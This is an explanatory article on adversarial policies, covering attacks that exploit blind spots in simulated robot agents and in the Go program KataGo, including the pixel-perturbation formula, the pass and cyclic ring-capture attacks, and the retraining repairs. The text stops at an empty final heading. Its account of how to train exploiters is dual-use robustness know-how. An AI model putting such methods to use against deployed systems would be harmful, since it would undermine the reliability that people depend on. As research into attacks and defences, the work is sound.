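# Adversarial policies: how weak opponents beat strong AI players, from simulated robots to Go

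## The definition and the first experiments, on simulated robots (2017 to 2020)

An adversarial policy is an agent trained to beat one particular AI system by provoking its mistakes, while playing the game badly by any ordinary standard. *Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) introduced the term with the example of a simulated humanoid robot playing You Shall Not Pass, a game in which a runner tries to reach a finish line and a blocker tries to stop it. The adversarial blocker drops to the ground and stays there with its limbs at odd angles, and the runner falls over without being touched. This blocker won 86% of episodes, while a normal blocker that had learned to get in the way won 47% against the same runner.

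A policy is the rule an agent uses to pick its next action from what it observes. For these robots, the rule is a neural network. Reinforcement learning (RL) trains the network by trial and error, strengthening behaviour that earns more reward. In a game, the agent also needs opponents to train against. In self-play, it plays current or earlier copies of itself or, if the game has two different roles, of another agent that is learning the other role.

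The robot games are zero-sum, meaning that one side's gain is the other's loss. Gleave and colleagues kept to such games because a successful attack in a partly cooperative activity like driving need not expose a flaw. Even the best possible driving policy may suffer when another driver wants to cause trouble. In a two-player zero-sum game, however, perfect play guarantees a certain average result against any opponent, so any shortfall is the player's own mistake.

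### Earlier attacks: altered pixels

Researchers already knew that neural networks are easy to fool if one can tamper with their input. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, often by too little for a person to notice, so that a network gets it wrong. Most of the early work concerned image classifiers. Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, carried the idea over to agents that play Atari video games from the screen image. Their basic method shifts every pixel by a small amount ε, in whichever direction pushes the network hardest away from the action it currently prefers:

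$$\eta = \epsilon \,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y))$$

Here x is the image, θ the network's weights, y the weighting the network gives to the possible actions, and J a measure of error that is low when y favours the preferred action. With pixel brightness on a scale from 0 to 1 and ε at 0.001, the agent's score in many cases fell by half or more. Storing the image in ordinary 8-bit format erases a change that small. The attack also worked, though less strongly, when the attacker computed the changes on a different network trained for the same game.

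Kos and Song (2017), in *Delving into Adversarial Attacks on Deep Policies*, found that in the game Pong such changes did far more damage than random noise. They also found that attacking the roughly 120 frames per episode in which the agent was closest to scoring did much more harm than attacking every tenth frame, which comes to about the same number of frames.

Attacks that add noise to a victim's observations assume that the attacker has direct access to its sensors. Gleave told MIT Technology Review (*Reinforcement-learning AIs are vulnerable to a new kind of attack*, 2020) that breaking a system by "adding a small amount of noise doesn't seem realistic". A pedestrian can wave at a self-driving car but cannot edit its camera image. A trader can place orders that appear in a rival's data feed but cannot rewrite anyone else's orders. Gleave and colleagues limit their attacker in the same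 way. It controls a second body in the same world and can change what the victim observes only by moving that body.

In a podcast interview, Filan (2020) asked Gleave whether the difference was slight, since the robots have no cameras and receive each other's joint positions as numbers. Gleave answered that the physics narrows the attacker's choices a good deal. Limbs cannot pass through each other, joints bend only so far, and a goalkeeper that leaves its area loses.

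### The formal set-up

The definition of an adversarial policy starts from a two-player Markov game. The game consists of a set of states, a set of actions for each player, a transition function T that gives the probability of each next state once both players have acted, and a reward function for each player. The symbol α stands for the adversary and ν for the victim.

Now freeze the victim. In any state s its action is a random draw from a fixed distribution $\pi_\nu(\cdot \mid s)$, and from the adversary's side that is no different in kind from friction or gravity. Averaging over the draw gives a new transition function with the victim's policy inside it:

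$$T_\alpha(s' \mid s, a_\alpha) = \sum_{a_\nu} \pi_\nu(a_\nu \mid s)\, T(s' \mid s, a_\alpha, a_\nu)$$

Because the victim's policy is fixed, the two-player game becomes a Markov decision process, the standard one-player problem that RL algorithms are designed to solve. The adversary is trained to maximize its expected sum of rewards $\sum_t \gamma^t R_\alpha$, where the discount γ (0.99 in the experiments) makes later rewards count slightly less. Training doesn't require access to the victim's weights, only the ability to play against it any number of times.

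The reduction depends on the victim being frozen. Garrido-Merchán (2026) points out in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* that treating other agents as part of the environment is exact when they are frozen but false while they are still learning. Gleave and colleagues defend the frozen victim as realistic, because developers of safety-critical systems normally test a model and then stop changing it. Freezing the victim still gives the attacker a large advantage. Gleave told Filan he had some sympathy for the victim, because someone who could wipe his memory and play him at chess over and over would probably find a way to make him blunder reliably too.

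The quantity that the adversary probes is exploitability. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, build it from the gap between what perfect play would earn, v*, and what a policy π earns against its best response b(π), the opponent that does the most damage to it:

$$\delta(\pi) = v^* - v(\pi, b(\pi))$$

In rock-paper-scissors, with +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, perfect play earns 0. Suppose a player chooses rock 50% of the time, paper 25% and scissors 25%. Against an opponent who always plays paper, the player loses half the games, ties a quarter and wins a quarter, for an average of −0.5 + 0.25 = −0.25 per game. An opponent who always plays rock breaks even, and one who always plays scissors loses 0.25 per game. Always playing paper is therefore the best response, and the player's exploitability is 0.25. A player who chooses each move equally often has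 an exploitability of 0. Two such players are in a Nash equilibrium, which means that neither can gain by changing policy alone.

A trained adversary gives only a lower bound on a player's exploitability, because RL may miss the best response. Testing the rock-heavy player only with constant rock, for example, would have shown no weakness. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025), a study of a poker-playing agent, gives the same warning about its own trained exploiter. Nobody knows v* for You Shall Not Pass, but the figures show that the runner and the normal blocker were not in equilibrium. If they had been, no other blocker could have done better than 47% against that runner, and one reached 86%.

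Exploitability is also a crude measure of strength. Timbers and colleagues observe that a strong chess program with one losing line and a program that always resigns are both maximally exploitable. They suggest also considering how much training an adversary needs to learn the exploit.

### Why self-play seemed a sufficient defence

The argument for self-play is that an opponent learns to exploit any weakness in the current policy because doing so earns reward, and the policy then has to learn to fix that weakness. Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues trained the robots that later became the victims. In *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition* (2017), they also valued self-play because it always provides an opponent of about the right strength. OpenAI, their employer, wrote in *Competitive Self Play* of "increasing confidence that self-play will be a core part of powerful AI systems".

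The theory guarantees less than this. Suppose that each player in turn computes a perfect best response to the other's latest policy. The thesis *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) proves that if the sequence of policies ever settles, it has reached a Nash equilibrium. It also gives a tiny game in which the sequence never settles and one player stays highly exploitable throughout, even though both players see everything. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) makes a stronger claim, that self-play provably converges in zero-sum games where both players see everything. The two claims can both be true under a condition given in the thesis, that each best response is correct in every position, including positions that the current opponent never brings about. An agent that learns from experience gets no practice in those positions, so this condition is hard for it to meet.

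Fictitious play, in which each player responds to the average of all the opponent's past policies, has a stronger guarantee. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Self-Play in Imperfect-Information Games* (2016) recounts that these averages converge to a Nash equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games. But the guarantee applies to the average policy, not the latest one, and it assumes that each player finds a nearly best response in every round. Practical self-play updates the policy in small steps and keeps the final network, so the guarantee doesn't cover it.

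Relying on self-play also means assuming that the game is transitive. Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019), in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, call a game transitive if each agent has a rating and the difference in ratings decides the outcome. In such a game, an agent that beats its latest copy also beats all the earlier ones. In a non-transitive game, such as rock, paper, scissors, A can beat B and B can beat C, yet C beats A, so self-play can go round in circles without making the agent stronger. Balduzzi and colleagues also warn that an agent that looks hopelessly outclassed may belong to a cycle that nobody has fully seen, which fits the robots well.

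Bansal and colleagues knew part of this. They trained each agent against randomly chosen old versions of its opponent because training only against the newest version worked badly. They also reported that long training runs produced agents that were overfitted to one particular opponent.

Plain self-play can still work. Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025), in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, ran over 7,000 training runs on five games small enough to calculate exploitability exactly. Well-tuned general-purpose RL algorithms did at least as well as methods based on game theory. One reason the researchers suggest for earlier failures is tuning with too little entropy regularisation, which rewards the policy for keeping its choices random. Bansal's team used no entropy bonus, but it is unclear whether one would have protected the robots.

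### Four games

Gleave and colleagues attacked the networks that OpenAI had released, so that nobody could put the result down to bad training on their part. The victims had practised for between 680 and 1,360 million timesteps. The games were these:

- **Kick and Defend**, a penalty shootout between a kicker and a goalkeeper, with three victims, all kickers.
- **You Shall Not Pass**, with one victim, the runner.
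- **Sumo Humans**, in which a humanoid wins by staying upright after its opponent has fallen, with three victims.
- **Sumo Ants**, the same contest between four-legged bodies, with four victims.

Each adversary started from a randomly initialised network and trained for 20 million timesteps, less than 3% of its victim's experience. Training took about eight hours on four processor cores and used Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the same algorithm that had trained the victims. PPO moves the policy towards actions that turned out better than expected and limits how much each update can change it. The only reward came at the end of an episode, positive for a win and negative for a loss or a tie. Gleave had not expected this to work, since a beginner almost never beats a competent opponent and so has little to learn from. He told Filan that his co-author Michael Dennis was stubborn enough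 to keep trying.

For comparison, the team also tested OpenAI's own trained opponents, an opponent that moved at random, and one that did not move at all. In You Shall Not Pass and both sumo games, the random and motionless opponents won less than 1% of the time, so an unfamiliar opponent was not enough by itself to make these victims lose. Kick and Defend is weaker evidence, because a goalkeeper wins whenever the kicker misses, and the random and motionless opponents won as often as 30% to 50% of the time. The adversary still outperformed the normal goalkeepers against the median victim, and it did so by wriggling on the ground without trying to block the ball.

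The original reward scheme may partly explain these surprising defeats. Bansal and colleagues gave blockers and goalkeepers extra reward for standing at the end, because this made play look more realistic, so a runner late in training would seldom have met an opponent that deliberately lay down. But the defeats were not an artefact of the scoring, since a runner that failed to cross the line lost 1,000 points in training whether or not the blocker was standing.

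The method achieved less in Sumo Humans, where the rules allow fewer contortions because an adversary that falls over loses at once. The adversary learned to kneel in a stable position in the centre of the ring. The first victim fell over trying to tackle it in 88% of games, but against the other two victims the adversary won only 62% and 45%, less than OpenAI's normal opponents managed.

Gleave also told Filan that when the team started the attack from one of the normal opponents instead of from scratch, the opponent did not improve any further. Victim and opponent had apparently settled into a local equilibrium, where no small change helps either side, and the winning strategy was very different from the opponent's. A copy of an agent also inherits that agent's blind spots, unlike a randomly initialised adversary.

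### Why the victims fail

If the adversary wins by influencing what the victim observes, a victim that cannot observe the adversary should be safe. Gleave and colleagues tested this by replacing the opponent's position in the victim's input with a constant value typical of the start of a game, leaving the victim's network unchanged. The blocker's win rates in You Shall Not Pass were as follows.

| Runner | Against the normal blocker | Against the adversary |
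|---|---|---|
| Sees its opponent | 47% | 86% |
| Cannot see its opponent | 78% | about 1% |

The blindfolded runner wins 99% of its games against the adversary but, as expected, does badly against a normal blocker, which it cannot see coming. Which runner is better depends on the blocker, so no single ranking can fit all four win rates. Self-play is based on the assumption that this kind of non-transitivity does not occur. Yet it occurred in games that look transitive, since professional footballers and sumo wrestlers reliably beat amateurs, as Gleave (2020) notes in *Physically realistic attacks on deep reinforcement learning*.

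The team also suspected that a victim is easier to attack when the adversary controls more of the numbers the victim observes. They could compare two sumo games, in which the victim observes 24 numbers for a humanoid opponent's joint positions and 15 for an ant's. The adversaries did win much less often in the ant game, but ants also have four legs and a low centre of mass, so they stay upright easily, whereas a humanoid has to balance constantly. Gleave conceded to Filan that they could not tell from the experiment which explanation was right. An ant attacking a humanoid would have been a cleaner test, but OpenAI had trained no victims for that match.

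Finally, the researchers recorded the activations of each victim's network, meaning the values its internal units take at each moment, and fitted a statistical model to those that occurred against a normal opponent. Under this model, the adversary caused the least probable activations of all. Gleave told Filan that random opponents produced much more probable ones, but the paper itself reports that they were only slightly more probable. Unusual activations may well be part of how the attack works, but they cannot fully explain it, because the random opponent caused activations almost as unusual and still almost never won outside Kick and Defend.

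Gleave's best guess, which he also gave to Filan, is that the losing players rely on cues that are useful but fragile. For example, a goalkeeper's posture might predict which way it will dive, so a kicker would learn to step the other way. An adversary that exaggerates this posture far beyond its normal range could then make the kicker overcorrect and lose its balance. Gleave did not claim that anyone understood the mechanism well.

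He also acknowledged that the victims were only "pretty good kickers". Attacks on the Go program KataGo later ended the expectation that programs that look several moves ahead, as the strongest Go programs do, would be harder to trick. The reasoning had been that an attack would have to work even after the program had considered its consequences. According to *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025), the adversaries that beat KataGo lose easily to human amateurs. The robot games are still used, and *Policy Disruption in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tests newer attacks on three of the four, as well as on simulated motorway driving.

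### Retraining the victim

The obvious defence is to train the victim against the adversary. Gleave and colleagues tried this in the game You Shall Not Pass, giving the victim, the runner, another 20 million timesteps of training. The adversary's win rate fell from about 87% to about 10%. But a runner trained only against the adversary no longer played well against a normal blocker. When the training mixed both kinds of opponent at random, the runner kept most of its skill, though the normal blocker's win rate still rose from 48% to 57%.

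Then they froze the retrained runners and ran the same attack again. It found new adversaries that won at least as often as the first one had and also beat the original runner. They played differently, lying flat on the ground and tripping the runner. Gleave saw this as progress, because the runner no longer collapsed just from seeing its opponent and the adversary had to make physical contact. The team proposed repeating the cycle with a growing pool of opponents, but they had run it only once, in a single game. Researchers later studied in Go whether further rounds would eventually leave no new adversaries to find.

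## How KataGo was beaten (2022 to 2023)

The robot victims were only moderately good at their games, so it was still unclear whether a very strong player would lose to the same kind of attack. Go was a natural game for testing this. AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol four games to one in March 2016, and Go programs have become much stronger since (Gleave, McLean and colleagues, 2023, *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes*). Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, attacked KataGo, the strongest Go program that anyone could download.

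The researchers chose KataGo because they expected it to be unusually hard to exploit. Go is itself a contest, so a program that wins nearly all its games should hold up against hostile opponents. Czarnecki and colleagues had also argued in 2020 that real-world games become more transitive as skill rises. If so, a player who beats KataGo but loses to a beginner should be very rare. Unlike the simulated robots, KataGo can also examine thousands of possible continuations before it moves.

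### The rules of Go, and how KataGo chooses a move

Black and White take turns placing stones on the intersections of a 19-by-19 grid. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A player who fills the last liberty of an opponent's group captures it and takes it off the board, whatever its size.

An eye is an empty point that a group encloses. The opponent can play there only if the move takes the group's last liberty, so a group with two separate eyes is permanently safe, or "alive". A group is "dead" if it cannot make two eyes or connect to a living group, even while its stones are still on the board. A dead group can come back to life if its owner captures the stones that surround it.

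A player may pass instead of placing a stone, and two passes in a row end the game. Each side then scores the points its stones occupy plus the empty points that only its own stones surround, and White gets 6.5 extra points for moving second. Human players agree which stones are dead and remove them before counting. Computers usually score by Tromp-Taylor rules, which treat every stone still on the board as alive, so one dead black stone in a large, otherwise empty white area stops White from scoring the empty points there. KataGo's version makes an exception only where White could pass for the rest of the game without losing the area.

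KataGo's network takes in a position and produces a probability for each possible next move (the policy) and an estimate of the chance of winning (the value). The program can play straight from the policy, which Go programmers call playing without search. Normally it runs a Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of continuations one position at a time. Each step starts at the current position and walks down the tree. When it is KataGo's turn in a position x, the walk takes the move to the position c with the highest value of

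$$\bar V(c) + \alpha\,\pi(c \mid x)\,\frac{\sqrt{S(x)-1}}{1+S(c)}$$

Here V̄(c) is the average value of the positions examined so far from c onwards, π is the network's probability for the move, S is the number of positions already in that part of the tree, and α is a constant. V̄ favours moves that have looked good so far. The rest of the formula favours moves that the network rates as plausible but the search has hardly explored. On the opponent's turns, the walk uses the same network to pick the reply that looks worst for KataGo. When the walk reaches a new position, the network evaluates it and the averages are updated. Programmers measure search in visits, the number of positions examined before each move. KataGo tends to play the move that the search explored most.

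Self-play trains the policy output to imitate the search's choices and the value output to predict who will win. Training the network that Wang and colleagues attacked took at least 15,881 V100 GPU days, where one V100 GPU day is a day of computing on one Nvidia V100 chip. They estimated that the network played like a weak professional without search, and at a superhuman level with about 128 visits or more.

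### How the attack works

The attacker may run a copy of KataGo and feed any position to its network, but may not look at the network's weights. As in the robot experiments, the victim is frozen. The adversary is a KataGo-style program with a much smaller network, of 6 blocks compared with the victim's 40. It starts from random weights because starting from a copy of the victim would have required access to the victim's weights. Wang and colleagues also thought that a random start would encourage the adversary to look for weaknesses, whereas a copy might just become a better Go player.

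The adversary plays against the victim instead of against itself. It trains only on positions from its own turns, because training on the victim's moves too would teach it to imitate the victim.

Wang and colleagues also had to change the search. Ordinary tree search assumes that the opponent chooses moves as the searching program would, which is true in self-play but not here. When the victim is to move, the modified search samples a reply from the victim's own policy, so the tree includes the blunders this victim is likely to make and the adversary can plan for them. This takes only one query to the victim's network per reply, but it models a victim that doesn't search, and so underestimates a victim that does. They also built a more accurate version that runs the victim's whole search at each of these points. That multiplies the computation by the victim's number of visits, so most of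 the experiments used the first version, with 600 visits for the adversary.

A network with random weights loses essentially every game against KataGo, but it can still learn from those games because KataGo's training method also teaches it to predict details such as who will own each point at the end. The researchers also used a curriculum. The KataGo project publishes its old networks, so the adversary could start against a weak one and move on to a stronger one whenever it was winning more than half its games. In the longer of the two main training runs, once the adversary could beat the newest network playing without search, the researchers gave that network search and kept increasing its visits until they reached 131,072.

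### Winning by a pass

Against KataGo without search, an adversary won 1,047 of 1,048 games (99.9%). Training it took 20.4 V100 GPU days, 0.13% of the compute used to train KataGo. This pass-adversary secures one corner and scatters stones over the rest of the board, where KataGo surrounds them but doesn't capture them. When KataGo passes, the adversary passes too, which ends the game. The adversary scores its corner because it contains no enemy stones, while KataGo gets nothing for the empty points around the scattered stones. In a sample of 250 games, KataGo passed and lost in 247. After KataGo's last move, its network typically predicted a win by about 134 points, but KataGo lost by an average of 86.

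Human players would have called the scattered stones dead and given KataGo the win, so readers of the LessWrong post *Adversarial Policies Beat Professional Level Go AIs* argued over whether the attack exploited anything more than a scoring technicality. The option that makes KataGo end decided games early for the benefit of human opponents was off, though some suspected it had made KataGo pass. Another suspicion was that KataGo had learned under different rules. Wang and colleagues reply that KataGo trained on many sets of rules, that its network receives the current rules as input, and that no other set was more common in training than the one they used. David Wu, KataGo's main developer, estimated that this set made up a few percent of the training data, or perhaps 10% to 20% counting rule sets that differ from it only in details such as ko and self-capture, which should not matter for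 this attack.

So KataGo lost under rules it had practised and was set to play by. That settles the argument about the rules, but the attack was still minor, because a little search almost stops it. When KataGo used 8 visits, the adversary's win rate fell to 15%. An adversary that simulated KataGo's search exactly won 88% of games at 8 visits, but only 8% at 16. Wang wrote online that the team was already working on attacks with "no weird rule technicalities".

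The researchers patched KataGo to force the adversary to find a different attack. The patched program could not pass while it had any legal move outside its own completely secure territory. The pass-adversary lost all 1,000 games against it. The patched program was only slightly weaker than the original, winning 456 of 1,000 games against it when neither used search. But the patch created a new weakness in positions called seki, where whoever moves first loses stones and the right move is to pass. One adversary learned to steer the patched program into such positions, but that adversary lost to the unpatched program.

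### Capturing a ring

Wang and colleagues then ran the same attack against the patched KataGo. The new adversary won with what they call the cyclic attack, in which it gets KataGo to build a large ring of connected stones and then captures the ring. Kellin Pelrine, a 6-dan amateur and the team's Go expert, analysed a typical game move by move for *Adversarial policies in Go*, a website run by FAR AI, the research organisation behind the project. In that game, KataGo played Black with 1,600 visits.

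White plays poor moves from the start, and by move 9 KataGo, playing Black, estimates its chance of winning at above 90%. A strong human playing Black would be equally confident of winning. At move 20 White starts a small group in one quarter of the board that soon looks dead. White's other stones mostly stay near the edges, and Black takes over the centre. The team suspects that Black's control of the centre helps White later, because KataGo is so strong there that it can apparently safely ignore a few moves in that area.

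At move 74 White starts to use the "dead" stones. The black stones around them have joined up into a ring, and over more than a hundred moves White surrounds the ring from the outside. With enemy stones inside and outside it, the ring is now in the same danger as any other large group cut off from the rest of Black's stones. KataGo could still save it as late as move 189, and would then win by a huge margin. Pelrine judged that even someone who had played for only a few months might find a move that saves it. KataGo plays elsewhere, and White wins by 83.5 points after another 109 moves.

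In most of the games it loses this way, KataGo's estimate of its chances of winning stays above 99% until very late, often until one move before the capture. Sometimes the estimate swings back and forth instead. In one game with 4,096 visits, FAR AI recorded an estimate of 91% at move 248, below 1% at move 250 and above 99% at move 254. The estimate fell below 1% again at move 266, returned to 99% at move 268, and dropped below 1% for good at move 272, one move before the adversary captured the ring.

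The results of the cyclic attack were as follows. In every match the adversary had 600 visits.

| KataGo version | KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patched | No search | 1,048 | 100% |
| Original | No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| Patched | 4,096 | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| Original | 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| Original | 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| Original | 10 million | 50 | 72% |

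The adversary does at least as well against the original program as against the patched one, so it isn't exploiting a side effect of the patch. The last two rows are based on few games, so the true win rate at 10 million visits could be anywhere from just under 60% to a little over 80%.

Training the adversary took 2,223 V100 GPU days, or 14% of what KataGo's training took. After about half of that, the adversary was already winning 94% of games at 4,096 visits, so much less training would have been enough to show the problem. The adversary played only about a million games, against KataGo's 57 million, but its games took a lot of compute because the victim searched so deeply in the later ones.

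### How much search helps

More search helps KataGo, and unlimited search would in principle prevent every mistake. The team's Go expert picked out ten positions in which KataGo, with 1,600 visits, had played a move that gave up its last chance to win. With 500,000 visits, it found a winning move in eight of them. But the adversary still won most of its games when KataGo used ten million visits per move, which takes over an hour per move on good consumer hardware.

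For roughly the first 500 million training steps, the adversary had trouble beating victims that used search, probably because its traps closed within a move or two. Training against deeper search taught it to trap the ring further in advance. In games against KataGo with 10 million visits, the adversary captured the ring on average 8.4 moves after KataGo's last chance to save it, compared with 6.4 in games from an earlier stage against a victim with 1,600 visits. The researchers also took five positions from games that KataGo had lost with 1 million visits and gave it a billion. It still chose a losing move in all five. That is a small sample, but a billion visits is roughly a hundred times what programs use in computer tournaments.

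### The adversary is a weak player

An attacker could also beat KataGo by training a better Go program, but that would reveal nothing about blind spots. Wang and colleagues therefore tested the adversaries against people. FAR AI's *Human games* reports that Tony Wang, the paper's lead author and a novice at Go, beat the cyclic adversary by 36.5 points with one colour and by 65.5 with the other. He beat the pass-adversary by more than 250 points both times. The team also ran the cyclic adversary for a month on KGS, a public Go server, where it played over 2,300 games and settled at about 17 kyu, a beginner's rank.

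These tests were slightly unfair to the adversary, because its search still predicted KataGo's replies when it was playing a person. Wang and colleagues doubt that a better model of its opponents would have helped much, since the adversary also did badly against some old KataGo networks. A novice beats the adversary, the adversary beats KataGo, and KataGo beats professionals. So non-transitivity persists at high levels of skill, at least when someone searches for it.

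### Other programs, and wins by hand

Timbers and colleagues trained an exploiter that beat another strong Go program, a proprietary replica of AlphaZero, whose training method KataGo follows. They worked at about the same time as Wang and colleagues and in much the same way. Their exploiter also drew the victim's replies from the victim's own policy and trained on a curriculum, which ran from 1 visit to 800. They report a win rate of around 90%. Wang and colleagues read the graph of these results as 90% against the replica without search and 65% at 800 visits. Wang and colleagues could not test the replica themselves, and their estimates of its strength at 800 visits range from about the 300th-best human to slightly better than the best.

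Timbers and colleagues also compared two versions of AlphaZero that differed only in how their value estimates were trained. A developer who chose the winner of a direct match between them would have chosen the version that was easier to exploit. The better version won about 77% of their games, but when the exploiter was trained without a curriculum, it beat that version in about 40% of games and the worse version in only about 20%.

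The adversary trained on KataGo did much worse against programs it hadn't trained against. It won 8 of 132 games (6.1%) against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 (3.5%) against ELF OpenGo, both set to play well enough to beat top professionals. An experienced Go player, commenting on LessWrong's copy of *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes*, offered an explanation that fits these results. All the neural-network programs misjudge the final positions in the same way, but the adversary had memorised particular sequences for luring KataGo into them. Another program chooses differently between moves that look equally good, so it may avoid the trap without detecting it.

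A person can adapt to such differences. Pelrine studied the adversary's games, worked out the plan and carried it out himself. He first set up a small group for the program to surround, then surrounded the resulting ring and made sure he could capture it before the program reacted. He also had to hold enough of the rest of the board for the capture to decide the game. According to Engadget's *Human convincingly beats AI at Go with help from a bot*, he played without computer help.

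On KGS, Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against JBXKata005, a customised version of KataGo that was the strongest program available on the server at the time. In the remaining game he captured the ring, but the program had enough points elsewhere to win. He also beat it after giving it nine handicap stones, so it had nine stones on the board before he placed his first. With that advantage, a human professional would be practically certain to beat anyone. Pelrine also beat KataGo and Leela Zero at 100,000 visits each, and won 6 of 9 games against Leela Zero at 4,096 visits.

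### The objection about the attacker's advantages

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that KataGo was bound to have some weakness, since nobody plays Go perfectly. Their attacker played a million games against a fixed version of KataGo, could query its network during every search, and used as much computing as one V100 chip can do in six years. It is reasonable to ask what this shows about opponents in ordinary life. Timbers and colleagues similarly suggest that if attackers have too little access to probe a system, its developers may be justified in caring more about its results in normal play.

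Pelrine's wins address much of this, because they show that someone who knows the trick can use it without any computing or special access. He beat JBXKata005, which had no connection with the team, within a handful of games and without querying its network. He also did not rely on an exact sequence of moves that the opponent could avoid by varying its play.

Pelrine learned the plan from the adversary's games, so his wins are no evidence that a person could have discovered it alone. Players had trained with KataGo and used it to analyse their games since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, none of them had exploited this weakness. The objection therefore holds for discovering the attack, but an attacker has to find the weakness only once, and can do so on a public program before attacking a private one. Other players have since used the cyclic attack to beat several more programs,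 including FineArt, which Tencent has never released.

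## Why KataGo misjudges rings of stones, and the attempts to repair it (December 2022 to 2026)

The cyclic attack works on programs that different teams trained separately, so they probably share the weakness it exploits. David Wu proposed an explanation soon after the attack appeared, and in December 2022 he began changing KataGo's training to remove the weakness. FAR AI's researchers then attacked the repaired versions and tried two repairs of their own.

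### Counting liberties around a ring

KataGo used a convolutional network. Each convolutional layer combines the information at every point on the board with that of its immediate neighbours, so information about a distant liberty has to pass through many layers. Wu hypothesized that the network learned to count a group's liberties by passing running totals from stone to stone. He compared this, writing as lightvector in *Ars Technica article about go*, a thread on a Go forum, to walking along the group in every direction and adding up liberties and eyes until the group ends. A ring has no end, so someone walking along it would keep going round and count the same liberties two, three or four times.

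The numbers below are an illustration, not measurements from KataGo. A group has four stretches of stones, A to D, which touch 1, 0, 2 and 1 liberties, for a total of 4. The count starts at A and moves towards D.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own liberties | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Running total, first pass | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Second pass, if D connects back to A | 5 | 5 | 7 | 8 |
| Third pass | 9 | 9 | 11 | 12 |

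If the group is a line, the count stops at D and is correct. It is also correct for a group with branches, because every branch ends. In a ring with 4 liberties, however, the count reaches 12 after three laps. Suppose the enemy group inside the ring has 7 liberties. When two groups are each trying to capture the other, the one with fewer liberties usually loses, so the ring needs urgent defense. A network that counts 12 liberties instead of 4 would evaluate the ring as safe and leave it undefended.

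To count a ring's liberties correctly, the network would have to track which ones it had already counted. Wu argued that this is harder to learn and that self-play provides little training signal for it. He estimated that fewer than 0.1% of games contain large rings that aren't already safe for some other reason. Small rings, such as the stones around a one-point eye, cause no trouble because a few layers can cover the whole shape and such rings are common in the training data.

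KataGo may make a similar error with eyes. A false eye is one that normally doesn't help a group survive. In a podcast interview, adapted as Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, Wu describes a rule of thumb that an eye is usually false if the opponent holds at least two of the four points diagonally next to it. But a group that loops back on itself can live with two eyes that look false by this rule. People get this wrong at first too, though most understand it soon after someone explains it.

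### Testing the explanation

Wu compared positions in which a group surrounded some enemy stones. KataGo misjudged the position when the surrounding group linked back to itself in a ring. The error disappeared when he broke the link but kept the enemy stones surrounded. The error occurred whether most of the ring's liberties lay outside it or were shared with the stones inside.

In a similar test, Wang and colleagues broke a ring by changing the colour of one stone or a neighbouring pair, or by moving one stone a single space. They chose changes that did not alter the best move or the safety of any group, yet many versions of KataGo judged the boards with and without the ring very differently. They then compared the network's activations on the two boards. In layer 26 of about 40, two or three of the 256 channels (each a grid with one value per point) differed across the entire board. The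 same channels stood out when they compared the original network with a later one that had trained on rings. In a control position whose ring was already broken, moving a stone had no such effect.

The error shows most clearly at layer 26 but may start earlier, since the two networks began to diverge at around layers 16 to 22. The tests are good evidence that the ring shape causes the error, but nobody has traced the counting procedure. Wu acknowledged in early 2023 that he had no direct confirmation of the explanation, but he was more than 70% confident that convolutional networks and a shortage of examples were the main reasons for the error.

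### Training on ring positions

In mid-December 2022, Wu began starting about 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games from positions in which a cyclic attack was under way. He picked these positions by hand from the adversary's games and spent hours adding contrasting examples, such as the same group with different numbers of liberties. As Go players online found more kinds of ring, he added those too, and the share rose to a few tenths of a percent. KataGo's judgement of many ring positions changed dramatically within two months, which suggests that such positions had been very rare in self-play before.

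The original adversary had won all 50 of its games against the last network from before the change when KataGo used 200 visits. Against a network from May 2023, it won 5.9% of games when KataGo played without search and none of 400 games when KataGo used 1,600 visits.

Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the repaired networks. After another 1,155 V100 GPU days, it won 47% of games against the May 2023 network at 4,096 visits and 7 of 40 at 100,000 visits. It still captured rings but built them around the middle of one side of the board instead of a corner.

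Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) attacked newer KataGo networks in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*. After further training, their adversary beat KataGo's December 2023 network in 65% of games at 4,096 visits and 27% at 65,536. In February 2024, Wu added positions from this adversary's games to KataGo's training. By May, the adversary's win rate at 4,096 visits had dropped to 3%.

The researchers took the adversary that had beaten the May 2023 network and trained it against the May 2024 network for 293 GPU days. It learned to make a larger, oblong ring and won 75% of games at 4,096 visits and 56% at 65,536. By then, KataGo had been training on ring positions for well over a year. The researchers stopped training the adversary to save compute, although it was still improving.

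### The gift attack

Tseng and colleagues also looked for weaknesses in KataGo unrelated to rings. They took an early version of the original adversary, from before it learned the cyclic attack, and trained it against the December 2023 network. It learned a new strategy, the gift attack, and won 91% of games against that network at 512 visits. They estimate that KataGo is already superhuman at 64 visits.

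The trick depends on superko, a rule that stops games from repeating forever by forbidding moves that recreate an earlier board position. KataGo plays a needless stone that lets the adversary capture two stones. KataGo then needs to capture one stone back, but superko forbids it, and one of the adversary's dead groups comes back to life. In one game that FAR AI published, more than 100 ordinary moves passed before anything unusual happened.

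KataGo trained with superko rules, and its input marks the moves that superko forbids, but Wu found that changing the superko rule did not change its predictions in these positions. He suspects that the network overgeneralises from ordinary games, in which similar shapes appear fairly often and are harmless. The mistake takes only two or three moves, so a deeper search usually finds it, and the gift attack works much less well at high visit counts than the best cyclic attacks. After Wu added gift positions to the training data, the same adversary lost all 200 games against the May 2024 network at 512 visits.

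### Nine rounds of attack and defence

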